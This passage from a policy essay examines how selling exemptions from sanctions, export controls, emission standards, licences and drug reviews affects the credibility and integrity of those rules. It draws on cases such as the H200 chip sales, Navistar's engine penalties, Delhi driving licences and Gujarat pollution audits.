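Sanctions are usually meant to change what a government does, so lifting them once it complies is part of the plan. In work on coercion, Cebul stresses that a target needs to believe it will be left alone if it complies, as well as that it will suffer if it doesn't. A security-minded government would be quite likely to grant relief that a target has earned, so observers have no reason to think worse of a government that does.

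According to GIGA, a German research institute, less than half of sanctions end because the target made meaningful concessions. The European Union, for example, resumed development aid to Sudan in 2002 although the Sudanese government had hardly changed. Observers should therefore expect some unearned relief even from governments that don't sell sanctions relief.

Relief for third parties may have nothing to do with the target's conduct. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, notes that little research exists on American sanctions waivers and suggests that the waivers may signal an unwillingness to enforce. Allies also protect their own trade. When Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, they at first left out Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds, France's imports of uranium and Italy's exports of luxury goods.

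When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil in November 2018, it exempted eight buyers, including China and India, for about six months. The law made such exemptions conditional on each buyer reducing its purchases from Iran. Although the buyers were third parties, these reductions served the purpose of the sanctions, much as a required safeguard serves the purpose of a safety restriction. The government let the exemptions lapse in May 2019, so a temporary waiver does not have to become permanent.

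Hungary's exemption from the sanctions on Russian energy more closely resembles the chip sales. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. On 7 November Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, visited the White House and left with an exemption. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hungary committed the same day to buy American liquefied natural gas worth roughly $600 million and agreed to a contract of about $114 million for American nuclear fuel.

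Whether Hungary bought the exemption is debatable. The Jerusalem Post's *US grants Hungary exemption on Russia sanctions after warm Trump-Orban meeting* (2025) says the exemption "includes" the commitment to buy gas, which makes the commitment sound like a condition. But Trump gave a different reason that day, saying Hungary would find it very difficult to get oil and gas elsewhere because "they don't have the advantage of having a sea" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Lauds Orban, ‘Looking At’ Russian Sanctions Exemption*, 2025). That is true, and a security-minded government might have accepted it as a reason.

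The purchases may also have helped the sanctions a little, since American gas and nuclear fuel can replace Russian supplies. But they don't replace Russian oil, which Hungary could keep buying.

The two governments disagreed about how long the exemption would last. Orbán described a "general, indefinite exemption", while a White House official said it was for one year, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Grants Hungary Exemption on Russian Oil in Orban Win* (2025). In September 2026 Hungary was asking for another year, the Russian news agency Interfax (2026) reported, but it got about four months. Budapest Business Journal's *U.S. Extends Guidance on Hungary’s Russian Oil Imports Until March 2027* (2026) says the extension covers crude oil that the Hungarian company MOL receives through the Druzhba pipeline. An exemption that Washington described as lasting one year will have lasted at least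 sixteen months, though the shorter renewal suggests that officials still cared about the restriction.

In March 2026 the United States issued a much broader exemption for Russian oil, due to expire on 11 April. War in the Middle East had made oil scarce, and the price of Russia's main export blend had risen from a little over $50 a barrel to about $75. Because the exemption had an obvious reason and nobody appears to have paid for it, it gives some idea of how observers react when payment isn't involved.

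Observers disagreed about what the US suspension of Russian sanctions signaled. In the International Bar Association's *US suspension of Russian sanctions undermines efforts to end war in Ukraine*, the association's director, Mark Ellis, predicted that Vladimir Putin would conclude he could wait the sanctions out. A commentator interviewed by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, saw nothing unusual, because the United States had always adjusted its Russian sanctions with waivers and carve-outs as circumstances changed. If that is right, observers already expected waivers and learned little from another one.

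The discount on Russian oil is a rough measure of how much traders fear enforcement. Buyers have demanded an extra discount since the October 2025 sanctions, partly because dealing in Russian oil might get them into trouble. UnHerd, a British magazine, expected the exemption to shrink that discount even if Washington let the exemption expire on time. If the discount stayed small after that, it would suggest that traders had become less afraid of enforcement. It could also mean that other oil was scarce, since buyers then pay more for Russian oil.

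| Exemption | Who received it | What they gave in return | Did that serve the restriction's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian oil, 2018 | Eight buyers | Smaller purchases from Iran | Yes |
| Hungary, 2025 | A buyer of Russian energy | Orders for American gas and nuclear fuel | Partly, at best |
| Russian oil, March 2026 | Buyers of Russian oil | Nothing | No |
| H200 chips, 2026 | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | A 25 percent duty | No |

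Washington has also refused a large company. In 2017 the Treasury denied ExxonMobil a waiver to resume drilling in the Black Sea with Rosneft, according to *ExxonMobil Just Challenged Trump to Get Serious With Russia Policy* (Nephew, Rowat and Cianciolo, 2017). The refusal was more impressive because ExxonMobil's former chief executive was secretary of state at the time. By the logic of the earlier example, it should have strengthened the belief that the sanctions were about Russia's conduct.

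One exemption can also prompt requests for more. A witness told Canadian members of parliament that once a government makes exceptions to sanctions for domestic political reasons, everyone else asks for the same and the result is "a Swiss cheese of sanctions" (openparliament.ca). The witness added that a government that exempts its own industries looks hypocritical when it asks poorer countries to join the sanctions. Both effects seem plausible whether exemptions are free or sold. Charging a price might reduce requests, but it would also make a refusal harder to explain to somebody willing to pay.

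### How Beijing, allies and Congress reacted to the chip sales

Beijing did not act as if it had just won a concession. It waited until August 2026 to let ByteDance and Tencent take the first deliveries of H200s, under import licences that it grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

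Chinese officials may have concluded that an American licence was too unreliable to build an industry on. The president had personally set the licence's price, so it could become more expensive or disappear, and by then Washington had already banned the H20 and allowed it again. But China was trying to make its own chips long before the sales, and it would have had good reason to shelter Huawei from Nvidia even if the licences had been free and permanent. China's reaction is consistent with the idea that the sale damaged the signal, but China would probably have reacted in much the same way even if the signal had been undamaged.

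Allies' inferences matter most for the controls. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, partly because the United States asked them to. A Dutch or Japanese manufacturer could fairly ask why it should give up Chinese customers whom Nvidia is allowed to supply for a fee. Countries that host data centres have had a similar complaint since November, because Washington now limits the computing power they can rent to China while still letting firms pay to sell chips there directly.

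Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's warning that allies would see American security principles as negotiable is weak evidence of what allies think. Allied governments that rely on American protection have reasons to keep such complaints private, so their conduct would be better evidence than their public statements. If the Dutch government loosened its own controls and cited the H200 sale, or asked Washington for an exemption in return for an investment, that would support Krishnamoorthi's claim.

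Congress has been much more open. The Democrats who objected to the payment had political reasons to attack the administration whatever they privately concluded. Criticism from Republicans is more informative, because questioning a president of their own party is awkward for them. But the two Republican chairmen who questioned Huang for eleven hours warned more about the danger of the chips than about the payment.

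These reactions also bear on Fearon's idea of tying hands, which depends on domestic audiences punishing a leader who goes back on his word. The administration kept approving chip sales despite the early criticism, so the political punishment for selling was evidently bearable, though it may have grown since. Washington tightened its rules while Congress was investigating, and if other governments see a connection between the two, they may expect the next sale to be harder.

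### Whether a bad reputation spreads

Some scholars doubt that past retreats matter much. They think governments judge each other by power and by what is at stake in the current dispute. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American crises since the Second World War and found that a threat's success did not depend on whether the United States had followed through on earlier ones, according to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, which disputes her conclusion. War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) quotes a Russian foreign policy editor who dismissed the idea that Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria had encouraged Putin to invade Ukraine, saying the two crises "had nothing to do with one another".

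Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think sceptics have looked for the effects of reputation too late, once a crisis has begun. By then, leaders have already used the past to judge how much the other side cares, so they talk about its interests and don't mention its record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had been making deals rather than fighting since the Suez crisis of 1956. Somebody who studied only the weeks after the invasion would have missed that reasoning.

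Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea using records of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. After allowing for how often a country got into disputes, one that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Countries that had only watched it yield were also about 60 percent more likely to challenge it. That figure is more relevant to allies and firms, which are watching the chip sales from outside.

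The effect depended heavily on the subject. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. By analogy, selling exemptions for one chip should do most harm to limits on the next chip and much less to limits in other areas, such as dangerous biological research. Kleinberg's results complicate this. Even in trade disputes, a government's general record of carrying out sanctions threats predicted more success, while its record of doing so in earlier trade disputes predicted less.

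A reputation might instead belong to a leader. The president chose the 25 percent rate himself, so foreign governments could reasonably see the sale as a habit of his and wait to see what his successor does. Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve*, the subject of an RJISSF roundtable, that scholars should pay more attention to individual leaders. The book's *Conclusion* reports evidence from experiments and case studies that leaders acquire their own reputations, though the state's existing reputation influences those reputations.

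Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, however, found that countries whose leader had backed down and then left office faced about as many challenges as those whose leader had backed down and was still in office. The two findings are compatible if a new leader inherits the old reputation and can then slowly change it. A successor who wanted to restore confidence in the chip limits would probably have to turn down some money first.

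These studies measure what happens after a government backs down. None of them covers paid exemptions, and a paid licence with conditions is at most a partial retreat. So the studies support the view that a retreat makes later limits on the same subject less believable, but they can't show whether taking money makes the loss of credibility worse. Wei has compiled a dataset of American sanctions waivers, which could help answer that. A researcher would need to add what each recipient gave in return, then check whether later targets resisted more after paid waivers than after free ones.

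## Future compliance: expecting the next exemption

Firms often have to judge the next restriction earlier than foreign governments, which can wait to see how Washington handles it. A new engine or chip takes years to design, so a firm has to decide whether to spend money on compliance long before it knows whether the government will stick to the rule.

### Why governments relent

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described the problem using houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, paying for flood defences is better than letting the houses flood, so the government pays. People foresee this, so they build there anyway.

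Economists call a policy like this *time-inconsistent*, because the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The government can mean what it announces, later make a sensible decision, and still end up paying for a dam.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed something similar in socialist economies. State-owned firms that lost money rarely closed, because the state rescued them with subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans or permission to raise prices. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. He thought the expectation of rescue caused much of the harm, because managers who counted on it had more reason to court officials than to cut costs.

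A restriction is soft in the same way if firms expect exemptions from it, though it is less soft if they have to pay for them.

### When a firm prepares

Suppose it costs a firm 80 to comply today. If it doesn't, it will lose 200 when the restriction takes effect, unless the government is selling exemptions, in which case it will pay 50. If *p* is the chance of a sale, waiting costs on average

50*p* + 200(1 − *p*) = 200 − 150*p*.

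That is more than 80 as long as *p* is below 0.8, so the firm invests unless it puts the chance of a sale above 0.8. If exemptions were free, it would invest only if it put the chance of getting one below 0.6. So for any given chance of getting an exemption, charging for it makes firms more willing to invest. Charging discourages investment only if it also makes exemptions more likely, which it may well do, since the government gets something in return for granting them.

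The chance that the government will sell a firm an exemption also depends on what other firms do. If only one firm in ten has failed to comply, the government can refuse it and customers will buy from the other nine, but if none of the ten has complied, a refusal would shut down the industry. Suppose the chance of a sale is 20 percent when all the other firms have complied, and rises by eight percentage points for every 10 percent of them that have not.

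| Share of other firms unprepared | Chance of a sale | Average cost of waiting | Cost of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 170 | 80 |
| A quarter | 40% | 140 | 80 |
| Half | 60% | 110 | 80 |
| Three quarters | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| All | 100% | 50 | 80 |

A firm that expects the others to prepare for a restriction will prepare too. If it expects more than three quarters of them to wait for an exemption, it will also wait, and the government will probably give in, as the firms expected. One well-publicised sale of an exemption could therefore push an industry from preparing to waiting just by changing what firms expect of each other.

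Firms also do better if they all wait, because each then pays 50 instead of 80. A trade association would have good reason to tell its members and the newspapers that the standard is impossible to meet.

The government can prevent this by charging more than 80 for an exemption. Waiting then costs a firm more than preparing, no matter how many other firms wait. But the government has to know what compliance costs, and it has to keep to its price even when a whole industry is unprepared. Congress tried to write such a price into law for truck engines.

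### Navistar's engines

Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has allowed makers of heavy truck engines to sell engines that miss an emission standard if they pay a *nonconformance penalty*. Although it is called a penalty, it is an exemption that manufacturers can buy at published rates. The manufacturer gets a certificate to sell the engine and isn't liable for recalls over emissions between the standard and the higher level it has paid for.

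Congress worried that a standard requiring new technology might drive a "technological laggard" out of business, according to EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later* (2026). Letting such a firm pay a penalty was meant to keep it in business until it caught up. By law, the penalty must increase with the excess emissions, rise over time, and remove any competitive disadvantage to firms that comply. EPA also sets an upper limit on emissions that firms cannot pay to exceed.

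EPA bases the top charge on the compliance costs of a firm at the industry's 90th percentile, to remove the advantage of not complying. If compliance costs a typical firm 80 and a 90th-percentile firm 110, the charge is about 110, so most firms should find it cheaper to comply.

In 2001 EPA ordered a 95 percent cut by 2010 in heavy truck engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. No technology at the time could achieve it. Most manufacturers met the standard by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a system that treats the exhaust with a chemical, according to *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Navistar chose to recirculate exhaust gas through the engine instead. Its engines missed the standard, but it could still sell them legally by using emission credits it had saved.

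In October 2011 Navistar told EPA that its credits would run out the following year. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the company said it would have to stop making its heaviest engines and trucks for the American market unless it could pay for an exemption. In January 2012 EPA issued an interim rule without the usual public comment. The rule let manufacturers sell heavy engines that emitted up to two and a half times the standard if they paid up to $1,919 per engine.

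Volvo, Mack, Daimler, Detroit Diesel and Cummins, which had invested in compliance, sued EPA. In June the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because EPA had no good reason to skip public comment. The court agreed with the five manufacturers that the rule's only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". The judges said that these payments were a temporary bridge for firms that had made every effort to comply, and doubted that $1,919 was enough to protect the firms that had complied.

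The next month Navistar announced it would switch to its rivals' technology. In September EPA issued a final rule with a top charge of $3,775, nearly double the old one. EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) attributes the increase mainly to new information about the prices of fuel and of the fluid that the rival system uses. The charge came to about $1,260 for each tenth of a gram over the standard, and the maximum could have passed $5,000 by 2015.

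The rivals sued again and won again in the D.C. Circuit, in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). EPA's regulations allowed the payments only if substantial work "will be required" to meet a standard. But this standard had taken full effect in 2010, and most of the industry had already done the work. EPA had changed the wording to "is required" without giving notice. It had never before proposed such payments after a standard took effect. By the time the court ruled in December 2013, the payments hardly mattered, because EPA's lawyer expected Navistar's engines to comply by the start of 2014.

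### How well the payment worked

The payment let Navistar keep selling engines until it could comply, but it is less clear that the payment pushed the company to comply. Navistar announced its switch within weeks of the court's first ruling, so the prospect of losing the exemption may have mattered more than its price.

At least at first, the payment was too low to remove the advantage of not complying. DieselNet reports that Navistar recorded a $10 million charge for the payments in the second quarter of 2012. If Navistar paid the top rate for heavy engines, that charge covered about 5,200 engines, for which it would have owed nearly $20 million at the rate EPA later settled on. Navistar's president, Troy Clarke, said the final rule would not affect vehicles certified under the interim one, according to FleetOwner, so the company apparently did not have to pay the difference.

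Navistar's failure to prepare looks more like a bad engineering decision than a plan to pay for an exemption. The court thought Navistar had bet on making its own technology work before its credits ran out, and EPA says manufacturers have historically paid only when they couldn't comply. Navistar did have some reason to expect an exemption, because EPA had offered this option in five rounds between 1985 and 2002. But its rivals knew this too, and they still spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compliance.

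The history since then is less reassuring. In 2023 EPA cut the NOx limit for 2027 engines from 200 milligrams to 35. In July 2026 it proposed letting manufacturers that needed more time pay up to just under $7,000 per engine (Wolfe, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, 2026). Paccar and Cummins plan to use the reprieve, while Daimler's Detroit brand will switch entirely to compliant engines at the start of 2027, according to Overdrive's *Detroit stays course with 2027 engines, owner-ops worry over EPA changes* (2026). Cummins was one of the companies that had sued over Navistar's payments.

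| | Interim rule, January 2012 | Final rule, September 2012 | Proposal, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top payment per engine | $1,919 | $3,775 | Just under $7,000 |
| Timing | Two years after the standard took full effect | Same | Months before the standard takes effect |
| Firms that wanted it | Navistar | Navistar | Several, including Paccar and Cummins |
| Outcome | Struck down, June 2012 | Struck down, December 2013 | Not final by mid-November 2026 |

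According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, EPA says most manufacturers had already planned 2027 engines that meet the standard. If so, some firms that were ready or nearly ready to comply are now delaying because they can pay. But a firm that had prepared could also want more time. Cummins is introducing its new engines gradually from January, and EPA wants to give manufacturers time to check that new emission controls are reliable on the road.

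The price of an exemption may also be too low again. An industry analyst estimates that compliance adds $8,000 to $12,000 to the price of a truck, according to Carrier Atlas' *EPA 2027 engine compliance adds $8,000 to $12,000 per Class 8 truck*. A manufacturer that pays instead of complying could undercut Daimler by $1,000 to $5,000. The comparison is rough, because a truck's price may include more than the cost of complying.

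The expectation of a change had affected the industry even before EPA published its proposal. According to Mobility Engineering's *ACT 2026* (2026), an executive at International (formerly Navistar) said in spring 2026 that the company didn't want to set prices under the existing rules and then have a new proposal force everyone to change course. Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) noted that on 16 November fleets were still waiting for the final rule. Daimler had meanwhile committed to engines that its competitors might not have to match.

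These cases suggest that the timing of an exemption matters at least as much as its existence. Truck makers invested heavily under a system that had sold exemptions for decades, because they could expect the price to be high and the relief to be temporary. They had more reason to hold back investment when the government reopened the terms shortly before the deadline.

### What regulators learn from selling

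A regulator that sells exemptions might come to depend on the money. It might impose restrictions so that it can sell exemptions from them, as the Supreme Court predicted in *Nollan*. The political economist Fred McChesney used the term *rent extraction* for a related practice, in which politicians threaten an industry with a costly law and collect contributions for dropping it.

Governments have come to rely on such revenue before. The English Crown sold private individuals the power to exempt others from statutes, until Parliament outlawed such grants in the Statute of Monopolies of 1624. Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009) that North Carolina counties issued more traffic tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but not fewer after it rose.

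The traffic study shows that a need for revenue can influence enforcement, but not that it leads to more exemptions. Speeding tickets are penalties, so a government that needs money from them will enforce the rule more. To raise money from exemptions, a government has to keep the rule strict enough that firms will pay to escape it, and then exempt most of them.

The engine payments provide little evidence of either problem. The money goes to the United States government, and EPA said in 2012 that its concern was the harm to Navistar and its workers, customers and suppliers. EPA has also considered and decided against offering such payments for several other standards, including some for gasoline and methanol engines. An agency looking for revenue would presumably have offered them more freely.

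EPA may have learned a different lesson, that selling an exemption is easier than shutting down a manufacturer. In 2012 it stretched its own criteria to sell one. In 2026 it proposed payments again, for a standard it said most manufacturers had planned to meet. This is the softness Kornai described, and it can occur even if the regulator doesn't want the money.

The evidence from chips is mixed. The United States first sold licences for the H20, then for the stronger H200 at a higher rate, as one would expect if it had come to want the revenue. But even at its best quarterly pace, the duty would bring in only about $2.4 billion a year, less than 0.1% of federal revenue. The government also tightened its export rules in November 2026 despite the risk to that income, so it doesn't seem to depend on it.

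There is little sign, either, that the government restricted chips in order to sell exemptions. The controls began nearly three years before anyone asked for a share of the revenue. The H20 ban of April 2025 looks more suspicious because the demand for payment came only four months later. But a government that had planned the sale from the start would probably have asked for payment before promising approval in July.

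### A price ceiling can protect a strict rule

Some economists think governments should promise in advance to sell exemptions at a fixed price. Under cap and trade, this is called a *safety valve*. If permits become too expensive, the government sells extra ones at the fixed price. This loosens the limit, but firms know the maximum cost of compliance, so they have less reason to campaign for repeal.

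In the example above, suppose the government promises never to sell an exemption, but the firm thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the restriction will be repealed before it takes effect. Waiting then costs the firm 60 on average (30 percent of 200), less than the 80 it costs to comply, so it waits. Now suppose the government offers exemptions at 90 and the firm believes the restriction will last. Waiting costs 90, so the firm invests in compliance. The rule with a price ceiling is less strict as written, but it gets more firms to comply.

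EPA made this argument for the engine payments, saying that without them it might have needed to set more cautious standards in case one manufacturer couldn't keep up. EPA was defending its own programme, but the argument seems plausible, because an agency that would have to close a large truck maker to enforce a rule has good reason to write a weaker one.

Los Angeles's market for nitrogen oxide permits had no firm price ceiling, and during California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, permit prices rose roughly tenfold. Regulators then temporarily removed the larger power plants from the market and let them pay a fixed fee per ton instead. The fee acted as a price ceiling for those plants, but it came too late to help anyone plan. Companies that had cut their emissions early, hoping to sell permits to the plants, lost their best customers.

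A ceiling doesn't guarantee that a rule will keep its force. Carmakers faced a fixed charge for missing fuel economy standards, but Congress cut it to zero in 2025.

A price ceiling also works poorly where harm rises steeply, for the reasons Weitzman gave. The engine rules partly address this with an upper limit on emissions, which was 0.50 grams in 2012. Navistar could pay to exceed the standard of 0.20 grams, but no payment would have allowed an engine that emitted 0.60.

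Britain's Renewables Obligation dealt better with the problem of firms waiting for each other. From 2002, electricity suppliers had to prove with certificates that a rising share of their power came from renewable sources, or pay a *buy-out price* that began at £30 per megawatt-hour. Apart from administrative costs, the money went to suppliers in proportion to the number of certificates they had presented.

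Suppose suppliers needed 100 certificates and presented only 60. They would pay £1,200 for the missing 40, and that money would be returned as £20 for each certificate presented. A certificate would then be worth £50 to a supplier (the £30 it saved plus the £20 it received). If suppliers presented 90, a certificate would be worth only about £33, so complying was more profitable when fewer other suppliers complied.

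The same arrangement would change the earlier example even if firms were certain that exemptions would be on sale for 50. If nine of the ten firms waited, the tenth could spend 80 preparing and collect 450 from the others. About four firms would end up waiting and six preparing, instead of all ten waiting as they would without the sharing. Sharing the payments would also remove the government's financial reason to sell exemptions. Navistar's payments went to the government, and the rivals that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compliance had to go to court.

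## Pay-to-play licensing: what a bought licence certifies

EPA had to know the emissions of Navistar's engines to set the charge, so the company's payments didn't hide anything about them. Payment can do more damage when it buys a driving licence or a drug approval, because people rely on those as proof that somebody has checked the driver or the drug. Taxi passengers, for example, rely on the licence instead of testing the driver themselves.

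Suppose 1,000 people apply for a licence and 600 of them are safe. The test passes 90 percent of the safe applicants and 10 percent of the unsafe ones.

| How applicants get the licence | Safe holders | Unsafe holders | Share who are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by passing the test | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| By passing, or by paying after they fail (half do) | 570 | 220 | 72% |
| By paying, with no test | 600 | 400 | 60% |

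In the last row the holders are no safer than the applicants were, so the licence shows only that they paid.

A fee for taking the test does no such damage, and it can even help by deterring unsafe applicants. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to everyone, applicants know whether they are safe, and the test costs 50 whether or not they pass. If safe applicants pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, a safe applicant expects to gain 40 and applies, while an unsafe one expects to lose 40 and does not. If the 50 is due only on passing, the unsafe applicant expects to gain 5 and so has a reason to apply.

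When applicants can pay instead of taking a test, those who would fail it usually have the most to gain from paying. A price alone could in principle separate safe applicants from unsafe ones, but only if the safe ones always valued the licence more.

### Driving licences in Delhi

Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 people applying for driving licences in New Delhi. An applicant there first gets a learner's licence, waits at least 30 days, and then takes a road test for the permanent one. The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. They promised one group a large bonus for getting the permanent licence within 31 days, offered another free driving lessons straight away, and asked the third only to report back. Once applicants had their licences, the researchers gave them a surprise road test.

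People in the bonus group were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a licence than the comparison group, and they got it about 40 percent faster. But 69 percent of them failed the surprise test, meaning they knew so little about how a car works that the examiner refused to take them on the road.

About three quarters of applicants eventually hired an agent, a private go-between who deals with the licensing office. Only 12 percent of the agents' customers took the official test, compared with nearly everyone who applied without an agent, and they were much more likely to fail the surprise test. The researchers saw no applicant bribe an official directly. Applicants paid about 1,130 rupees on average, while the official fees were 450, and most of the difference went to agents.

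Good drivers had a reason to pay too. About 35 percent of people who began by taking the official test failed it, and their driving ability did not affect their chances. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that officials failed people arbitrarily to push them towards agents. If so, this is a small-scale example of the needlessly strict rules that the Supreme Court predicted in *Nollan*.

The free lessons produced better drivers, but in the 2006 paper they barely raised the chance of getting a licence. The published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, reports that the lesson group was more likely to get a licence than the comparison group. The main result in both versions is that the bonus group was more likely to get licences without being able to drive.

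The researchers also sent actors to ask agents for help with different problems. An actor who said he had no time to learn to drive got the same price as anyone else. But agents often turned away actors without proof of age or address, and almost none could shorten the 30-day wait. Bertrand and colleagues think the difference may be what a supervisor can check later. The file shows dates and missing documents, but not whether the applicant can drive.

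If that is right, payment can most easily influence the parts of a safety review that depend on an official's judgement. For the chip licences, a laboratory can measure an H200's speed, and another can repeat the measurement. But an official has to judge whether a Chinese buyer will keep the chip away from the military, and a poor judgement may go unnoticed for years.

The comparison with Delhi is limited because a bought licence there looked exactly like an earned one, so nobody who relied on it could tell the difference. When a government openly charges for an exemption, people know the firm paid and can give the approval less weight.

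### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Payment can also spoil a test that does take place, if those being tested choose and pay the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution for the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under this system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from the certificates about which plants were clean.

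The researchers then tried a different system for two years. According to 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants sampled in Ahmedabad and Surat got the new system. The others went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent agencies repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

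The auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants then cut their emissions. The cut in emissions matters most, because it means the old certificates had been letting plants pollute more. Once a plant could no longer count on a favourable report, it had a reason to clean up.

The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might not work, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of a second visit could save money by not measuring anything. The experiment does suggest that an industry can safely pay for its own inspections if no plant decides which inspector gets the money. Auditors hired by AI companies don't meet that condition.

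### Fees and vouchers for drug review

American drugmakers have paid for the review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company that submitted a new drug with clinical data in the 2025 fiscal year owed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $4.3 million. The company does not get the money back if the agency rejects the drug, so this is a cost-recovery fee. Most of the revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already on the market, but the agency's incentive to approve more is limited because the government sets the total in advance, as it does for nuclear reactor fees.

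In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it can meet by either approving or rejecting an application. It now aims to decide on most ordinary applications within ten months and on priority ones within six.

Drug companies can also buy a faster review. In 2007 Congress created the *priority review voucher* to encourage work on neglected tropical diseases, which mostly affect people too poor to pay much for medicine. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug gets a voucher for a six-month review of another drug, and it may sell the voucher. Congress later extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases. In 2015 AbbVie paid $350 million for one voucher.

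The voucher does not lower the standard for approval. Novartis, the first company to use one, asked the FDA to approve its drug Ilaris for a form of gout, and the agency declined in 2011. The FDA does not sell guaranteed approval, though a company willing to pay $350 million for a decision four months sooner would presumably pay much more for it.

FDA officials have complained that vouchers pull reviewers away from drugs that patients need more urgently. This harms the other applicants in the queue and their patients, but a doctor who prescribes a drug approved with a voucher can rely on the approval as much as on any other.

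A newer programme puts more pressure on that separation. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promise decisions in one to two months to companies whose products serve national priorities, such as making drugs in the United States. An American factory may protect the supply of a drug, but it doesn't show that the drug works. The voucher still gives the company only speed, which is much better than giving it an approval. But the review is under more strain when the FDA promises to finish in two months what normally takes ten.

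### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

If reviewers rush to meet a deadline that comes with a fee, the fee has changed the test. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that deadlines caused drug approvals to cluster in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and more likely to get a severe new warning on the label.

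FDA staff disputed the data, and the three researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so a few cases can change the estimate a lot. Reviewers also finish easy cases early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may have had more problems to begin with, which would explain part of the pattern.

Ernst Berndt and colleagues, in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), compared drugs approved before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in the share later withdrawn for safety. But Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), found that drugs reviewed faster later had more reports of serious side effects.

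These results can all be true. The fees should have improved reviews by paying for more reviewers, while the deadlines should have made some decisions worse by rushing them, so the overall rate of withdrawals might hardly change. Faster approval also saves patients who would have died waiting for a good drug, so even a real increase in side effects wouldn't prove that the bargain was bad.

The more likely weakness is how the deadlines are set. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals, including the deadlines, with the drug industry. A drugmaker can't buy an approval, but the industry has a say in how long the agency may spend looking for reasons to refuse one. A regulator funded by such fees would do well to collect them without negotiating with the firms that pay them over how it conducts the test.

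### Political donations and tariff exemptions

The Delhi applicants knew what they were paying for, but it is harder to show that a payment bought anything when a firm donates to a political party and later gets an exemption from an official who never mentions the donation.

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies the tariffs that the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. The tariffs covered about $550 billion of imports a year, and companies could apply for exemptions. Officials were supposed to consider factors such as whether a product was available outside China. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that officials approved 1,022 of the 7,015 applications in the study, or about 15 percent.

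Companies were more likely to get an exemption if they had given money to the Republicans, who then held the presidency, and less likely if they had given to the Democrats. Spending on lobbying also improved their chances.

Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. A defender of the process could argue instead that donors and lobbyists get meetings, and that officials who hear a company's case in detail make better decisions. Fotak and colleagues call this the "information" channel. It might explain why Republican donors did well, but it doesn't easily explain why Democratic donors did badly, because a company that gave to Democrats knew as much about its own supply chain as one that gave to nobody.

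Companies chose which party to give to, so those that gave to different parties may also have differed in other ways that affected their applications. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues say that applications meeting the official criteria also did better, so donations alone did not decide the outcome. They add that the findings cover a single administration.

An exemption from these tariffs therefore reflected both the product and the company's politics, and an outsider couldn't tell from a single exemption how much each had mattered. This case is closer to the middle row of the table than to the last one. Companies may also have learned that a donation to the party in power is part of the cost of applying.

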